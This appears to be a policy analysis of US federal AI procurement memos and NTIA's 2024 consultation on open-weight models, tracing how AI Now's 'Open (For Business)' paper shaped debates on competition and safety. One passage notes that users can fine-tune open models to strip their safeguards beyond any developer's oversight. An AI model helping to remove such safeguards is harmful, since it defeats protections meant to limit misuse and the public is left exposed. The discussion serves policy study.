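Its replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, omits that clause but keeps much of the rest. The new administration also warned agencies against costly dependence on a single vendor. Where applicable, contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as help with transferring knowledge, portable data and models, and transparent licensing and pricing. OMB kept the list of pricing practices to look for almost word for word, including the preference for vendors without bulk pricing or minimum spending. It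 also kept the ban on training commercial AI on non-public agency data without consent. An agency can still negotiate over egress fees, but OMB no longer tells it to ask for services without them. The new terms applied to solicitations from 30 September 2025, almost six months after OMB had withdrawn the old ones.

In 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The new memo merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into "high-impact AI", which still requires minimum practices, and it kept waivers. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, lists waivers among the policy's main features, along with faster adoption and a strong preference for American products. The 2025 policy therefore combined pressure to adopt AI with a power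 to waive the safeguards, a combination AI Now had warned about in 2023.

In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still described M-25-21 as the replacement for Biden's policy, with similar elements but more flexibility for each agency. It had also found that agencies and vendors struggled to work out when in a purchase to assess an AI system's risks, because the AI guidance came on top of the government's ordinary purchasing rules.

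## Did AI Now think that open-weight models would loosen the large companies' hold on AI?

No submission from AI Now has turned up in NTIA's open-weight docket, NTIA-2023-0009. AI Now did not sign the civil-rights coalition's comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the National Fair Housing Alliance. It was also not among the 23 organisations that signed a letter to the Commerce Secretary, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Those signatories included the National Fair Housing Alliance and two organisations that had previously published with AI Now, Accountable Tech and Data & Society.

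The nearest thing to an AI Now position is an academic paper by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), *Open (For Business)*, which concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Myers West wrote it as a member of AI Now, with David Gray Widder of Carnegie Mellon University and Meredith Whittaker, the institute's co-founder, who had moved to the Signal Foundation. Its claims are therefore the three authors' and not the institute's. Widder and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a successor paper, published in *Nature* in November 2024, too late for NTIA's report.

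AI Now did not think that openness alone would loosen the large companies' hold on AI. The 2023 paper calls the most open kind of AI necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field. It takes no position on whether openness is good or bad in general.

### What a company gives away with the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, test it without the company's permission, and adapt it to a new purpose with some extra training, known as fine-tuning. Widder and colleagues sort these benefits into transparency, reusability and extensibility. The extent of each benefit depends on what else the developer releases. Meta let people download LLaMA-2 but disclosed little about the training data. It also wrote its own licence, which the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, does not recognise. The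 nonprofit EleutherAI released GPT-Neo with the training data, details of the training and a standard open-source licence.

Even EleutherAI could not give away everything that goes into a model. Public collections of web text need a lot of work before they are useful for training. The makers of BLOOM, another open model, combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. Developers also need chips, and they pay engineers as well as large numbers of low-paid workers who label data and rate a model's answers. A company with a popular search engine can offer its model to the people who already use that search engine, while a start-up with the same weights has to find its own users.

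An outsider with the weights can therefore modify a model but can't build its successor, and must wait for the original developer to release one. Offering the model to millions of people also takes a great deal of computing power, which the outsider usually has to rent from a large cloud company. Widder and colleagues cite what they call an "armchair estimate" that running ChatGPT took more computing power every week than training its GPT-4 model had taken altogether. If that is right, a competitor who got the weights for free would save less than 2% (one part in 53) of the computing needed to train such a model and run it for a year.

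But this calculation only works for a service as big as ChatGPT. A hospital that runs a model for its own staff has far fewer questions to answer, so training would have been most of the cost, and free weights remove that expense. Some models don't need cloud computing at all. NTIA's report from the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology's point that Mistral 7B can run on a laptop or even a phone. Widder and colleagues give the less encouraging example of Alpaca, a Stanford model that could run on one laptop. The team took down its public chatbot, partly because of the cost. The argument about computing power is strong for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI, but much weaker for an organisation that only wants to use a model without depending on OpenAI.

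### How a company can gain from giving a model away

Much of the paper is a history of companies that benefited from open software. Meta released PyTorch, its toolkit for building AI models, in 2017, and most academic AI researchers now use it. In 2023, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that PyTorch's wide use made it easier to fit other people's work into Meta's products. When the first LLaMA model leaked that year, outside programmers began improving it at no cost to Meta. In a leaked memo, a Google engineer concluded that Meta had obtained "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

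Cloud companies can also gain from software that someone else has made open-source. In 2019, Amazon built its own version of MongoDB, an open-source database, and sold it as a cloud service. Microsoft supported Meta's release of LLaMA-2 even though the model competed with those of Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Microsoft said a choice of models would help keep developers on its cloud, according to a Reuters report that NTIA cites.

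Large companies may also gain politically from openness. Widder and colleagues say they wrote the paper because the companies that openness was supposed to threaten were lobbying hardest to exempt open-source AI from regulation. Google and Microsoft's GitHub had both argued that the EU's AI Act would discourage open development. The paper also repeats an objection from the computer scientist Zeerak Talat that exempting the original model could leave the small firm that fine-tunes it with all the work of complying.

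These examples show that openness can be profitable, but not that everyone else loses by it. In one of them, IBM invested $1 billion in the open-source operating system Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft's dominance, according to the paper. AI Now should welcome cases like this, where one large company's self-interest works against another's market power. Meta's free models could weaken OpenAI's and Google's market power in the same way.

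The political argument is also hard to test. Widder and colleagues point out that GitHub wanted exemptions for open source while OpenAI wanted licences for future models above some level of capability, and that Microsoft stood to benefit from both. That may be right, but if openness and restriction both count as evidence of entrenchment, it isn't clear what would count against it. It is much easier to check their claim that, with very few exceptions, only a few large technology companies can build and deploy a large model from start to finish.

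### Is it too dangerous to release the weights?

NTIA also had to consider whether some weights should stay private for safety. In *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy recommended that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive and prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

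The best reason for such a restriction is that a release can't be undone. NTIA explains that users can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards and pass on the altered version, and that the developer can neither see what they do nor take the weights back. Widder and colleagues had asked why an open model would be more dangerous than a similar one rented through Microsoft's or Google's cloud, but left the question open. The answer is that the cloud company can watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

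In a comment from Stanford HAI (2024), 21 researchers signing in a personal capacity asked NTIA to look at "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, if a closed chatbot will write a convincing scam email, an open model that writes the same email adds little risk. To measure marginal risk, an assessor has to describe the threat, the existing attacks and defences, the evidence that open models make things worse, how well defences could adapt, and the remaining uncertainties.

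The researchers had reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found persuasive evidence of marginal risk in only one, child sexual abuse material. Their own preliminary assessment also found considerable risk from fake intimate images of real people. The lack of persuasive evidence for the other kinds of misuse put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, the reverse of AI Now's position in *Zero Trust AI Governance*. It didn't show that the open models of early 2024 were safe, let alone that later ones would be, and the researchers asked for more research funding.

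The same researchers held views close to Myers West's on market power. They expected open models to increase competition among companies that build products on a model, but not among the suppliers of chips and computing power. They cited her paper for the point about suppliers.

### Mozilla's case for openness

Mozilla and the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, were more hopeful about openness as a competition policy. The Open Technology Institute (2024) said in its comment that the rise of closed models largely reflected the power a few leading companies already had. Both organisations signed the letter *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, which argued that open models make it cheaper for small businesses to enter the market. The letter warned that export controls on weights could reduce competition, because small firms would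 have the most trouble getting licences.

Mozilla's most specific point, which NTIA quotes, was that open weights make it easier to switch suppliers. A company that builds its product on a closed model may have to rebuild much of it if the supplier raises prices or withdraws access. If it has downloaded an open model's weights instead, it can keep the model and move it to another cloud. AI Now wanted something very similar when it asked OMB to protect agencies from lock-in.

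Citing Myers West and her co-authors, Mozilla also told NTIA that openness alone would not make AI competitive. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) took much the same view and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. The two sides mostly disagreed about how much a partial benefit is worth. Mozilla seems to have the better case, because customers benefit from being able to leave a supplier even if they move to another very large cloud company.

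The civil-rights coalition thought the big cloud companies could limit that benefit, since no law required them to host open models and they could make those models harder or more expensive to use than their own. The coalition valued openness mainly because it helps outsiders check a system for discrimination, and it didn't want open models to be exempt from the rules.

### What NTIA concluded

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered whether to restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks, or accept and promote openness. It chose monitoring. It found that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but would not rule them out for the future. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to some models. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* and the Open Technology Institute both welcomed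 the report.

Waiting for evidence is risky because, as NTIA acknowledges, proof of a serious danger might appear only after somebody has released a model capable of it. NTIA's partial solution was to track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. If they take a year, the government has about a year's warning once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model.

NTIA is less consistent about competition. The executive summary says that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". But the competition chapter says that open weights are unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, though products built on those models may become more competitive. It adds that weights alone may create "the perception of more competition" while a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. This is nearly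 Myers West's position, and NTIA supports it far better than the claim in the summary.

To show the gap in resources, NTIA compared the $2.6 billion requested over six years for the National AI Research Resource with the more than $7 billion it estimated Meta would spend on AI chips in 2024 alone. The request comes to about $430 million a year for all the researchers the programme would serve, roughly a sixteenth of the Meta figure. Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had only hundreds of such chips. NTIA based its estimate on a modest price of $20,000 per chip. The estimate may include chips Meta bought before 2024, but it leaves out the company's other computing resources, staff and electricity.

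### How NTIA used Myers West's paper

The same chapter contains the clearest evidence that Myers West's work reached the administration. NTIA writes that "some commentators" have noticed a change in how technology companies treat open source, then quotes a sentence about how companies that once fought it now use it to "entrench dominance". Endnote 176 cites page 13 of *Open (For Business)*, where the sentence appears word for word.

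NTIA also quotes the paper in endnote 166, on the cost of computing power as a barrier to reusing even the most open models. It refers to the paper a third time in endnote 173, through Mozilla's comment. NTIA quotes two other comments on competition, from the civil-rights coalition and the Stanford-led group, and both had cited the paper for the points NTIA took from them. The paper's argument therefore reached NTIA in several ways, though neither AI Now nor Myers West appears to have filed anything.

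NTIA cites the paper directly here and uses the passage much as it was meant, whereas its accountability report used AI Now's criticism of audits to argue for stronger audits. But the passage is about ordinary software, and NTIA says only that something similar "may occur" with AI. NTIA then quotes Federal Trade Commission staff, who thought open weights could increase competition. The paper helped NTIA describe the problem but had little visible effect on its advice. The recommendations in the executive summary are about monitoring risk, and none would change who owns the computing power.

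### Open models since 2025

The Trump administration went further than NTIA. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models, partly so that American ones would become the standard abroad, but left each developer free to decide whether to release its weights. The plan also recognised that start-ups and academics often can't afford the long contracts that large cloud companies want, and proposed a better market for computing power. That fits Myers West's argument that weights are not enough. The plan's appeal to national rivalry also fits her account, since she and Kak had described such appeals as a political advantage for the big companies.

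The paper did not predict the success of Chinese companies. In July 2025, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, which ranked among the strongest open models. By December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese. They are still some months behind the best closed models, but close enough for many uses.

This weakens the paper's claim about who can build a large model. Moonshot is not one of the American giants that Widder and colleagues mainly had in mind, and it gives away a model that competes with theirs. American companies can use it instead of paying OpenAI or Google, so open weights have loosened the large companies' hold on models more than the paper led readers to expect. But Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, which owns a very large cloud business, so it is hardly independent of big technology companies.

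The rest of the argument has held up better. Kimi still needs chips and data centres, which an American business will often rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Distribution hasn't become much more open either. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that large technology companies protect their position by locking customers into products they already use, which a free model does nothing to prevent. Brookings' *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* likewise places the companies that dominated online platforms at the centre of AI.

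China's lead also makes the restrictions the Center for AI Policy wanted harder to carry out. NTIA warned in 2024 that the risks would remain unless other countries able to build such models also restricted them. A US ban on releasing weights would not bind Moonshot, and could give American users who want an open model more reason to choose a Chinese one.
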